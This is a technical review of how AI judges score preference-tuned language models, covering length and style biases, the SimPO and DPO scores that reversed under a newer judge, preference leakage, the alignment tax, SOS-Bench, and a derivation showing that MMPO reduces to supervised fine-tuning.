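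Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges mostly reward the information in longer answers. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval prompts in different styles and compared the results with its ordinary answers. Copying an answer three times lowered its win rate below 50%, and filling answers with unrelated detail lowered it much further. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. The researchers measured information by entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is. Entropy does not measure whether the added information is true or useful.

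Even if the extra detail is valuable, a raw win rate can overstate the effect of training. A prompt that asked GPT-4 for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 70.2%, without any training. Hu and colleagues also made a version of AlpacaEval in which the opponent's answer is about as long as the model's. DPO still improved the Tulu 2 models on this version, but by less than on the original. The controlled win rate is a better guide to whether tuning did more than lengthen the answers, though the raw one better measures which answers the judge likes.

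### Controlling for style

Headings, bold text and bullet points can also influence a judge. Li and colleagues added these features and length to Arena-Hard's Bradley–Terry model so that they could remove the estimated effects from a model's score. They tested this style control by giving Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct different instructions.

| Instruction to the model | Ordinary score | Style-controlled score |
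|---|---|---|
| None | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| Give more detail | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| Be chatty | 44.3 | 39.5 |
| Use more markdown | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| Avoid markdown | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the ordinary score by nine points but slightly lowered the controlled one. Li and colleagues conclude that models cannot game the controlled score through length or markdown (simple formatting marks for headings, bold text and lists). The results support only the claim that these instructions did not raise it. The same model's controlled scores still varied by almost seven points, and the version with more markdown scored lowest. The instruction may have made the answers worse, or the correction may have subtracted too much.

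### Do these benchmarks still agree with Chatbot Arena?

Liu, Liu and Cohan repeated the comparison with Chatbot Arena for 23 models in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025), using rankings from April 2025. The table shows their rank correlations alongside those that Dubois and colleagues and Li and colleagues published in 2024. Chatbot Arena publishes ordinary rankings and rankings corrected for style. The table also includes IFEval for comparison, which uses a program instead of an AI judge to check whether responses follow precise instructions.

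| Benchmark | Ordinary Arena, 2024 | Ordinary Arena, 2025 | Style-controlled Arena, 2024 | Style-controlled Arena, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.94 | 0.839 | – | 0.761 |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 0.98 | 0.815 | 0.881 | 0.746 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.932 | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.905 |
| Arena-Hard, style-controlled | – | 0.857 | 0.986 | 0.882 |
| IFEval | – | 0.893 | – | 0.919 |

Liu and colleagues report that every alignment benchmark they tested correlated less closely with Chatbot Arena than when the benchmark was released. They did not test MT-Bench. The drop was large for AlpacaEval, but for Arena-Hard it depends on which scores and rankings are compared. Arena-Hard's ordinary score correlated as closely with the ordinary Arena rankings in 2025 as in 2024.

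The researchers suggest that the newer models are stronger and therefore harder to rank. The choice of models matters. Li and colleagues obtained only 0.919 for length-controlled AlpacaEval in 2024 when they used 20 leading models instead of 38. Individual models could also rank very differently on the two measures. Gemini 1.5 Flash had the highest length-controlled win rate of the 23 models in 2025 but was ninth among them in the style-controlled Arena rankings.

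In 2025, the versions of AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard with length or style control correlated less with Arena rankings than the versions without it, even when those rankings were themselves style-controlled. The differences for AlpacaEval were small and, with 23 models, may be noise. Still, closer agreement with people is no longer a good argument for these corrections. The main argument for them now is that they make it harder to raise a win rate by padding responses.

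Of the benchmarks tested alone, IFEval correlated most strongly with the style-controlled rankings, although it does not measure which answer people would like. This is probably because the 23 models ranged from very weak to very strong, and stronger models tend to do better on everything. A correlation of 0.9 across such a range is therefore weak evidence that an AI judge can recognize the better of two similar answers. Alignment papers usually need a judge that can do this, because they compare versions of the same model.

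Chatbot Arena is also an imperfect standard. Dubois and colleagues note that its users may focus on surface features instead of accuracy, and Liu and colleagues describe its data collection as opaque. A judge that shares the users' weaknesses would agree more closely with their votes.

### Newer judges

Two audits from 2026 seem to disagree about whether judges still favour longer answers. Norman and colleagues found that the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict on MT-Bench was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They concluded that the bias had become much smaller, but warned against generalizing from one set of judging instructions.

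In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) used artificial pairs of responses that should be ties. In 50 pairs, one response was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. In others, the content was the same but only one response used markdown. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted response minus the share for the other, so 0 means no bias and 1 means the judge always preferred the longer or formatted response. All five of Soumik's judges were also in the larger audit.

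| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for longer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

The tests measure different things, because MT-Bench answers differ in many ways besides length. A judge can decide most pairs on other grounds and still choose the longer answer when the content is equal. Even so, the MT-Bench correlations are surprisingly low. The 21 judges agreed with 79–85% of the human votes, excluding ties, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* showed that surface form alone can predict about two-thirds of those votes. Judges that agree with people so often should show some correlation with length, unless that surface form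 had little to do with length.

Soumik's results are more useful for deciding whether a win rate needs correcting because they isolate length, though they come from only 50 pairs. They also show that the need for correction depends on the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro would probably overrate a model that learned to elaborate, while Claude Sonnet 4 might slightly underrate it. In 25 pairs where length did matter, because the shorter response was a cut-off version of the longer one, the five judges chose the complete response 88–100% of the time.

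Four of the five judges preferred markdown more strongly than they preferred length, and people did not fully share the preference for markdown. On 30 of the formatted pairs, two human annotators chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges 73–97%. AlpacaEval's length control does not correct for this bias, so a model could still raise its length-controlled win rate by learning to add headings and bullet points.

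Reward models, which developers use in training, can have similar weaknesses. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 biases, including length, and found that strong judges, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2, remained highly susceptible to several of them.

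## The same models re-scored by a newer judge

AI judges differ in how much they favour long or formatted answers, so a ranking of models can depend on the judge. Papers on preference tuning have mostly used versions of GPT-4 as the judge, and OpenAI has begun to shut these down. In October 2026, researchers who had lost access to one of them re-scored eight preference-tuned models with a newer judge. All eight now scored below the SFT baseline they had beaten in 2024.

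### How SimPO works

In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) introduced simple preference optimization, a variant of DPO, and released the models they compared it with. They wanted to close the gap between DPO's implicit reward and the probabilities a model uses when it writes. After DPO, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability per token in almost half of the training pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly.

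SimPO uses that average as the reward, so it needs no reference model. If $a(y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,|y|$ is the average for a response $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[a(y_w)-a(y_l)]-\gamma\big)\big].$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response, $\beta$ scales the rewards, and $\gamma$ is the margin by which the preferred response's reward should exceed the other's. For the Llama models in this case, Meng and colleagues set $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$.

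Suppose a preferred response has 100 tokens and a log-probability of −80, and a rejected one has 50 tokens and a log-probability of −50. The rejected response is more probable as a whole, but the preferred one has the higher average log-probability per token, −0.8 against −1.0. The preferred response's reward is −1.6 and the rejected one's is −2.0, a gap of 0.4. This is 0.6 short of the margin of 1.0, so the loss is 1.04. Without the margin, the loss would be 0.51.

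Both changes to DPO raised the Arena-Hard score in tests with Mistral-7B. Removing the division by length lowered the score from 16.6 to 9.4, and setting the margin $\gamma$ to zero lowered it to 11.7. As the margin grew, the model ranked more held-out pairs correctly, but its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose and then fell. As with DPO, more accurate ranking did not always come with better responses.

### The scores in 2024

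Meng and colleagues made the SFT baseline by fine-tuning the pretrained Llama-3-8B on UltraChat-200k, a dataset of conversations. They then trained this baseline with each preference-tuning method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses from various language models. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels.

GPT-4 Turbo (gpt-4-1106-preview) judged AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo both graded MT-Bench. R-DPO in the table is DPO with Park and colleagues' length penalty.

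| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo | MT-Bench, GPT-4 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2% | 4.6% | 5.2 | 6.6 | 3.3% |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 6.5 | 7.7 | 15.9% |
| R-DPO | 17.6% | 14.4% | 6.6 | 7.5 | 17.2% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 6.6 | 7.7 | 23.4% |

Every preference-tuned model beat the SFT model on all three benchmarks, and SimPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. The tuned models scored almost the same on MT-Bench, and Meng and colleagues thought the small differences might be random.

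Tuning Gemma-2-9B-it with SimPO also raised it from 36th to 25th place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the responses. This suggests that SimPO can produce gains that people notice, but this model had a stronger starting point and learned from a reward model's labels instead of GPT-4's.

### The scores in 2026

OpenAI shut down gpt-4-1106-preview on 26 March 2026, according to a user's post in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore could not run Arena-Hard with the judge that earlier papers had used. To see how much a new judge would matter, they re-evaluated Meng and colleagues' released models with GPT-4.1.

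They did this on two versions of Arena-Hard. Version 0.1 is the original benchmark, with an early GPT-4 as the opponent. Version 2.0 has new prompts and a stronger opponent, o3-mini. The table gives scores in per cent, with 95% confidence intervals in parentheses. It includes two methods not covered earlier: KTO, which learns from unpaired responses, and ORPO, which combines a preference term with imitation of the preferred response.

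| Model | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (2026) | v2.0 hard prompts, GPT-4.1 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3 (2.6–4.0) | **26.4** (24.5–28.1) | **9.2** (8.4–10.0) |
| CPO | 11.6 (10.4–13.2) | 22.4 (21.1–24.0) | 7.4 (6.7–8.3) |
| SimPO | **23.4** (21.6–25.4) | 20.1 (18.4–22.2) | 1.8 (1.4–2.2) |
| DPO | 15.9 (14.1–18.1) | 16.3 (14.9–17.9) | 2.3 (1.9–2.7) |
| R-DPO | 17.2 (15.7–18.5) | 14.5 (13.2–15.8) | 1.4 (1.1–1.7) |
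| IPO | 17.8 (16.0–19.5) | 13.4 (12.1–14.9) | 1.4 (1.1–1.8) |
| ORPO | 10.8 (9.6–12.3) | 12.4 (11.2–13.6) | 1.1 (0.7–1.5) |
| KTO | 12.5 (10.9–14.2) | 10.3 (9.2–11.4) | 0.7 (0.5–1.0) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.3 (8.9–11.5) | 7.7 (6.8–8.5) | 0.5 (0.3–0.7) |

Meng and colleagues' paper gives CPO's 2024 score as 5.8 in the main results and 11.6 in an appendix. The same AlpacaEval 2 scores appear in both places for CPO, SLiC-HF and a third method, but they are assigned to different methods, so one list probably has mislabeled rows. The table uses the appendix figures, which include confidence intervals. CPO's score rose sharply whichever figure is right.

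The SFT model went from last place to first, and the intervals are too narrow for sampling noise to explain this. Most of the other scores on v0.1 changed little. DPO's rose by 0.4 points, and only SFT's and CPO's moved by more than five. The two judges' v0.1 rankings of all nine models are almost unrelated, with a Kendall's tau of 0.06. Without SFT and CPO, tau is 0.62, so the judges broadly agreed about the other seven models.

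SimPO's lead over DPO on v0.1 shrank from 7.5 points to 3.8. On v2.0, DPO was slightly ahead, but their intervals overlapped.

### What could have reversed the ranking

On v0.1 the prompts and the opponent stayed the same, so neither can explain the reversal there. On v2.0 both changed along with the judge, and the stronger opponent probably explains why all the scores are so low.

GPT-4.1 may favor different kinds of answers than GPT-4 Turbo. A weaker preference for length would help the SFT model, whose answers were the shortest of the nine in 2024. But CPO's score also rose, and its answers were the longest, nearly twice as long as the SFT model's. Formatting could also explain the changes, but Qu and colleagues do not report how much markdown the models used or any scores corrected for style.

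GPT-4.1 could also be better at detecting mistakes, which would matter on Arena-Hard's technical prompts. If so, models that had stayed good at mathematics should have done well. But GPT-4.1 ranked ORPO seventh of nine on both versions of Arena-Hard, even though ORPO scored 50.0 on the grade-school mathematics test GSM8K in 2024, above the SFT model's 46.3. SimPO had scored only 31.5 on GSM8K and came third on v0.1. Better error detection is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

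The answers themselves may have changed. Meng and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at each step, but Qu and colleagues do not give their generation settings for this test. Some programs also put two start-of-text markers before a prompt instead of one when they use a newer version of the Llama 3 tokenizer, which may affect these models' Arena-Hard scores. This fault could have lowered the tuned models' scores while a more lenient judge raised every model's, leaving DPO's score roughly unchanged.

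A mix-up of models would produce a similar pattern. Meng and colleagues also used the label "SFT" for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Meta's own chat model, which scored 22.3 on Arena-Hard in 2024. That is much closer to 26.4 than the 3.3 scored by the SFT model in this comparison. There is no direct evidence of a mix-up, but a 23-point jump against the same opponent is large enough to be worth checking.

Qu and colleagues' appendix does not separate these causes. Having GPT-4.1 judge the 2024 answers, if they are still available, would isolate the effect of the judge. Until someone does this, the reversal is good evidence that Arena-Hard scores from different set-ups are not comparable, but weak evidence that preference tuning made the models worse.

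### Preference leakage

Another possible cause is that the original judge was related to the model that labelled the training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this bias, which resembles metric interference, in *Preference Leakage*. A "student" model trained on another model's output can pick up that model's style. A judge related to that model may then overrate the student because the judge is biased towards that style.

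To measure the effect, researchers had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral-7B on each set of answers, and did the same with Qwen2.5-14B. The three source models then judged the fine-tuned models against one another on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

Let $\text{WR}(i,j)$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student of model $i$ against the student of model $j$, and let $\text{WR}(i,i)$ be the rate that judge $i$ gives it in the same match. The preference leakage score is

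$$\text{PLS}(i,j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{WR}(i,i)-\text{AVG}(i,j)}{\text{AVG}(i,j)}+\frac{\text{WR}(j,j)-\text{AVG}(j,i)}{\text{AVG}(j,i)}\right),$$

where $\text{AVG}(i,j)$ is the mean of $\text{WR}(i,i)$ and $\text{WR}(i,j)$. Suppose each judge gives its own student a 60% win rate and the other student 40%. Each student's average is then 50%, its own judge is 20% above that, and the score is 20%.

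| Source models, also used as judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

The effect was large in every pair that included Gemini and close to zero in the other pair. In a match between two students, one student's win rate determines the other's, so the score measures only how far the two judges disagree in favour of their own students. It cannot show which judge is biased or which student is better.

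Li and colleagues then varied the relationship between judge and source, using the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. The score fell from 23.6% to 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the source models, and to 2.8% when they were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. The score also depended on the training method, and was 5.2% when the source models only chose between two responses that the student had written and the student learned from these choices by DPO.

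Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to tell the three students' answers apart was right 82.4% of the time. In a separate test, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style before judging, and to 9.8% when distinctive formatting was removed.

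### Could leakage explain the reversal?

GPT-4 labelled UltraFeedback, and GPT-4 Turbo was the original judge, so leakage may have inflated the tuned models' lead in 2024. The inflation was probably modest, because GPT-4 influenced these models mainly by choosing between responses. The source models had the same kind of influence in the DPO experiment, where the score was only 5.2% even though each source model was also the judge.

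Leakage does not explain the score changes under the new judge. GPT-4.1 also comes from OpenAI, and Li and colleagues' experiments treat GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo as one series, so GPT-4.1 would probably belong to it too. If so, it should also favour models trained on GPT-4's labels, though perhaps less strongly. If it had no such bias, the tuned models' scores should have fallen, but DPO's stayed the same while the SFT model's rose eightfold. CPO's score also rose, although CPO learned from the same labels as the others.

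Scoring the same answers with judges from several companies would help show how much of the 2024 lead came from leakage. GPT-4.1 is a poor choice for this because it is related to both the original judge and the labeller.

### Keeping AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench

Qu and colleagues concluded that scores from the new set-ups might not be comparable with earlier ones. They left Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation and used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench to test LSC-DPO, a method that adjusts DPO's $\beta$ during training.

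Caution about the Arena-Hard results is reasonable, because an unexplained reversal may come from a fault in the test, and a ranking based on it could mislead readers. AlpacaEval 2 gave more stable results. The SFT and DPO models that Qu and colleagues trained themselves had length-controlled win rates of 6.8% and 19.2%, close to Meng and colleagues' 6.2% and 18.2%. Qu and colleagues published the awkward Arena-Hard results instead of silently dropping the benchmark.

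But comparing methods within one paper only requires one judge to score them all under the same conditions, which GPT-4.1 could have done even if its scores did not match those from 2024. Qu and colleagues report no Arena-Hard score for LSC-DPO, so readers cannot tell whether it would also have fallen below the SFT model.

The judge's retirement is also an odd reason to prefer AlpacaEval 2, because Meng and colleagues used the same model, gpt-4-1106-preview, as both judge and opponent on that benchmark. Qu and colleagues say they followed the benchmark's official settings but do not name the judge. They may have run the test before the shutdown or used a substitute. If they used a substitute, their AlpacaEval 2 scores have the same problem as the Arena-Hard scores they set aside.

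With Llama-3-8B, LSC-DPO, SimPO and another DPO variant all scored 6.9 on MT-Bench, so the evidence that LSC-DPO is better than its strongest rivals comes mostly from AlpacaEval 2. LSC-DPO scored 22.7% there and SimPO 19.7%, with standard errors of about one point each. SimPO's lead over DPO was 3.8 points in 2024 but only 0.5 points in these new training runs, and with Qwen3-8B SimPO was slightly behind DPO.

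### Old judges in new papers

Other researchers still report results from the older judges. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) modifies SimPO by replacing $\beta$ and $\gamma$ with a single setting. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and opponent on AlpacaEval 2, and GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench.

Fan and colleagues probably copied their MT-Bench scores for earlier methods from Meng and colleagues' 2024 results in three of their four training set-ups. All 24 scores for the SFT model and seven established methods are identical in those set-ups, and independent runs would almost certainly have differed somewhere. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Fan and colleagues' own method scored 8.2, compared with 8.1 for the SFT model and 8.0 for DPO. A slight change in the judge or its settings since 2024 could account for differences that small.

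Switching to GPT-4.1 would help only temporarily, because OpenAI plans to shut it down on 14 January 2027, about three months after Qu and colleagues used it. OpenAI also warns that it may give as little as two weeks' notice before shutting down preview models, such as the judge Qu and colleagues originally used.

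## Preference gains set against tests of correctness, knowledge and safety

Fixed-answer benchmarks do not depend on a judge's taste, so they can help show whether a model that people or AI judges prefer is also more accurate. Since 2022, several papers have reported models that won more comparisons after preference tuning but scored the same or worse on these benchmarks.

### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

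Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT using the full RLHF pipeline. About 40 contracted labellers wrote example responses and ranked the models' responses, mostly to prompts from OpenAI's customers. On prompts from customers who were not in the training data, labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Labellers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

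RLHF also lowered GPT-3's scores on several public benchmarks. The researchers called this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of ability that comes with making a model behave as intended. To reduce it, they mixed pretraining text into the PPO stage by adding a term to the RLHF objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(x)\big].$$

The term rewards the policy for continuing to predict ordinary text well, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. In the paper, "InstructGPT" means the models trained with this mix. The table gives scores for the 175B models. Few-shot prompts include worked examples, unlike zero-shot prompts.

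| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation), zero-shot | 78.1 | 75.3 | 74.3 | **80.7** |
| HellaSwag, few-shot | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | **82.0** |
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension), zero-shot | **64.3** | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2, few-shot | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | **69.9** |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic), zero-shot | **27.5** | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
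| DROP, few-shot | 35.3 | **35.9** | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English, zero-shot | **38.9** | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English, few-shot | **39.9** | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |

With zero-shot prompts, adding pretraining text recovered 78% of the lost performance on SQuADv2, 69% on translation and only 15% on DROP. On HellaSwag, the model outperformed GPT-3. Labellers liked its responses about as much as those from the model trained without the added text. Strengthening the KL penalty worked less well. In tests on the 1.3B model, even a penalty 100 times the default did not eliminate the performance losses, and it sharply reduced the reward.

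Preference tuning accounts for only part of the alignment tax. On zero-shot DROP, the SFT model had already lost 11.7 of the 14.5 points. This split is approximate because the PPO models started from a different SFT model, which was trained for fewer epochs and with some pretraining text.

Part of the loss may come from how the models phrase their answers. DROP and SQuADv2 use an F1 score for word overlap, like ROUGE-1, and the translation test uses BLEU. If the expected answer is "25 to 44", the reply "people aged 25 to 44" is correct but gets an F1 of 0.75. A model that has learned to answer customers in full sentences would lose points on every question. With worked examples in the prompt, the SFT model did as well as GPT-3 on DROP, so it had not lost the ability to answer the questions. But phrasing cannot be the whole explanation, since the PPO model still scored well below GPT-3 when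 the prompt showed it the expected format.

The benchmarks also covered little of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' use, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Although preference training had lowered some of InstructGPT's benchmark scores, labellers preferred it to versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on two large collections of public benchmark tasks, 78% of the time for FLAN and 79% for T0.

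InstructGPT improved on some measures of accuracy. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

### Do larger models avoid the tax?

A month later, Bai and colleagues reported that the alignment tax depended on model size. They averaged scores on seven tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and the trivia test TriviaQA. RLHF lowered the scores of small models, but the 13B and 52B models improved with zero-shot prompts and scored about the same with few-shot prompts. RLHF also improved the programming scores of models that had already been fine-tuned on code. They warned that experiments on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

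Model size does not explain why the two papers' results differ, because InstructGPT's largest model was more than three times the size of Bai and colleagues' and its scores still fell. On zero-shot SQuADv2, PPO without pretraining text lowered the 1.3B model's score by 6.6 points and the 175B model's by 20.6. The larger model's drop was bigger partly because it started with a higher score.

The choice of tests may explain more. In five of Bai and colleagues' seven tests, the model picks from a list of options, so a change in how it phrases answers matters less. The one test on which their larger models did not improve was TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer. Unlike the other team, Bai and colleagues also did not fine-tune on example responses before reinforcement learning.

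Later preference-tuning methods have not removed the trade-off. In the 2024 tests, SimPO raised a model's Arena-Hard score but lowered its GSM8K accuracy by almost 15 points. The Olmo 3 team had to weigh chat scores against mathematics, code and reasoning scores when it chose a checkpoint.

### What SOS-Bench measures

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, asked whether higher scores from AI judges go along with better results on more concrete measures. They combined 19 existing benchmarks with known answers into SOS-Bench (Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark), which has 152,380 test items and reports three scores.

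| Score | Test items | Share of all items | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 22,550 | 14.8% | MMLU-Pro (12,000) |
| Instruction following | 740 | 0.5% | IFEval (540) |
| Safety | 129,090 | 84.7% | BBQ, a test of social bias (58,500) |

The "world knowledge" score also covers mathematics, coding and reasoning. The safety score includes WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which wrong answers count as safe, so a loss of knowledge can raise the score slightly. The instruction-following score is based on so few items that its margin of error is about 3.5 points, compared with 0.5 for knowledge and 0.3 for safety.

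The researchers then compared Llama-3-8B models before and after DPO. They had fine-tuned the models on three datasets and used UltraFeedback for DPO each time.

| SFT dataset | Knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-SFT-Mix | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

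Every time, the Arena-Hard score rose and knowledge fell by one to two points. In one case the Arena-Hard score more than doubled, to 40.8. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error. Safety clearly improved only for the Magpie model. A separate comparison of tuning methods in the same paper gives the UltraChat model a safety score of 46.8 after DPO instead of 48.5, so the direction of its small change is uncertain. In that comparison, all five methods raised the Arena-Hard score, but none improved all three SOS-Bench scores. ORPO slightly raised knowledge and instruction following and lowered safety by almost five points.

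All three DPO runs look like large improvements on Arena-Hard alone. The fixed-answer tests show that one model became noticeably safer and all three lost a little knowledge.

### Is a weak correlation the judge's fault?

Feuer and colleagues conclude that AI judges' preferences do not correlate with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. They also report correlations between whole leaderboards for eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench are collections of tests with known answers.

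| Pair of leaderboards | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

Eight models are too few to support firm conclusions. The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.42 to 0.86 for the correlation of 0.40, and 0.25 to 0.96 for the correlation of 0.81. The models were also all strong, which tends to weaken correlations. IFEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena was about 0.9 among the more varied models that Liu and colleagues compared.

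Even a precisely measured weak correlation would not show that the judge is wrong, because a judge could be right about every pair and still rank models differently from a safety test. Arena-Hard consists mostly of difficult technical requests, and whether a model would refuse to help with a crime has little bearing on which of two pieces of code is better.

A better test of the judge is to check what its verdicts depend on. Feuer and colleagues rewrote Arena-Hard's instructions so that the judge rated each pair of responses on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Four judges, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then scored a set of models. The table shows how closely the models' scores on each criterion followed their overall scores, averaged over the judges.

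| Criterion | Correlation with overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Style predicted the overall score almost perfectly, but correctness also predicted it well. These correlations cannot be used to tell which criterion drove the overall score, because the same judge gave all the ratings. A judge that liked a response for any reason may have rated it highly on several criteria. A factor analysis of 12,000 of GPT-4o's ratings fits this explanation, since one underlying factor accounted for much of the variation in correctness, completeness and style.

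The researchers' other experiment gives more direct evidence about causes. They took responses from the Magpie model after DPO, altered them all in the same way, and measured how much the model's Arena-Hard score fell, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Change to every response | Fall in score |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Shortened as much as possible | 63% |
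| Sarcastic tone | 96% |

The judge penalized a rude tone far more than a false statement, but making the response sarcastic meant rewriting all of it, while adding the error changed only one statement. In the paper's example, the only change to a plan of several hundred words for building a chatbot was that it advised *not* putting the data into a consistent format. The shortened version also lost helpful tips and comments on the code, so it may have deserved some of its penalty.

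Still, one wrong instruction can make a technical answer useless, and a 13% fall is small when every response contains an error. The judge was instructed to consider correctness, so this is a weakness in the judge rather than a difference in what the tests measure. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, so the effect may differ in size for stronger judges.

### MMPO and a 1.5-point gap

In October 2025, Najafi and Fyshe proposed MMPO in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* and reported that it improved win rates while damaging general ability less than DPO did. They measured general ability by average accuracy on ten tests, including MMLU and HellaSwag. For win rates, two AI judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each tuned model with its own SFT model on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts, with length controlled.

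Each model was trained for five epochs at three values of $\beta$. For each method, the table shows the checkpoint with the highest win rate.

| Model | MMPO win rate | MMPO accuracy | DPO win rate | DPO accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 135M | **68.1%** | **34.1%** | 16.3% | 32.8% |
| SmolLM2 360M | 67.5% | **36.5%** | **71.8%** | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | **67.3%** | **43.9%** | 51.5% | 43.7% |
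| Llama 3 8B | 63.4% | 54.8% | **64.5%** | **57.4%** |

At 360M, DPO had the best win rate but was 1.5 points less accurate than MMPO. That gap is sizeable for such a weak model, because random guessing on these ten tests would average about 29%. At 8B the trade-off disappeared, and DPO was ahead by 1.1 points in win rate and 2.6 in accuracy. The 8B models were the only ones trained by updating a small set of added weights, so size may not explain the difference.

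The formula for MMPO changes what this comparison means. Each response gets a score $s = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) + c$, where $c$ depends only on the reference model and fixed settings, including $\beta$. In the code that Najafi and Fyshe published, the loss for a pair is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}} = -\log\big(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l}\big) - \log\sigma(s_w-s_l).$$

Since $\sigma(s_w-s_l) = e^{s_w}/(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$, the last term equals $-s_w + \log(e^{s_w}+e^{s_l})$. The logarithms of the sum cancel, leaving

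$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMPO}} = -s_w = -\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - c_w.$$

The rejected response has dropped out, and $c_w$ does not change during training. MMPO is therefore supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses.

This explains why MMPO's results hardly varied with $\beta$, a stability that Najafi and Fyshe present as one of its main strengths. Changing $\beta$ changes only a constant, so it cannot affect training. They also tested a version without the step that normalizes the reference model's scores. That step also changes only the constant, so the differences they report must come from chance or rounding error.

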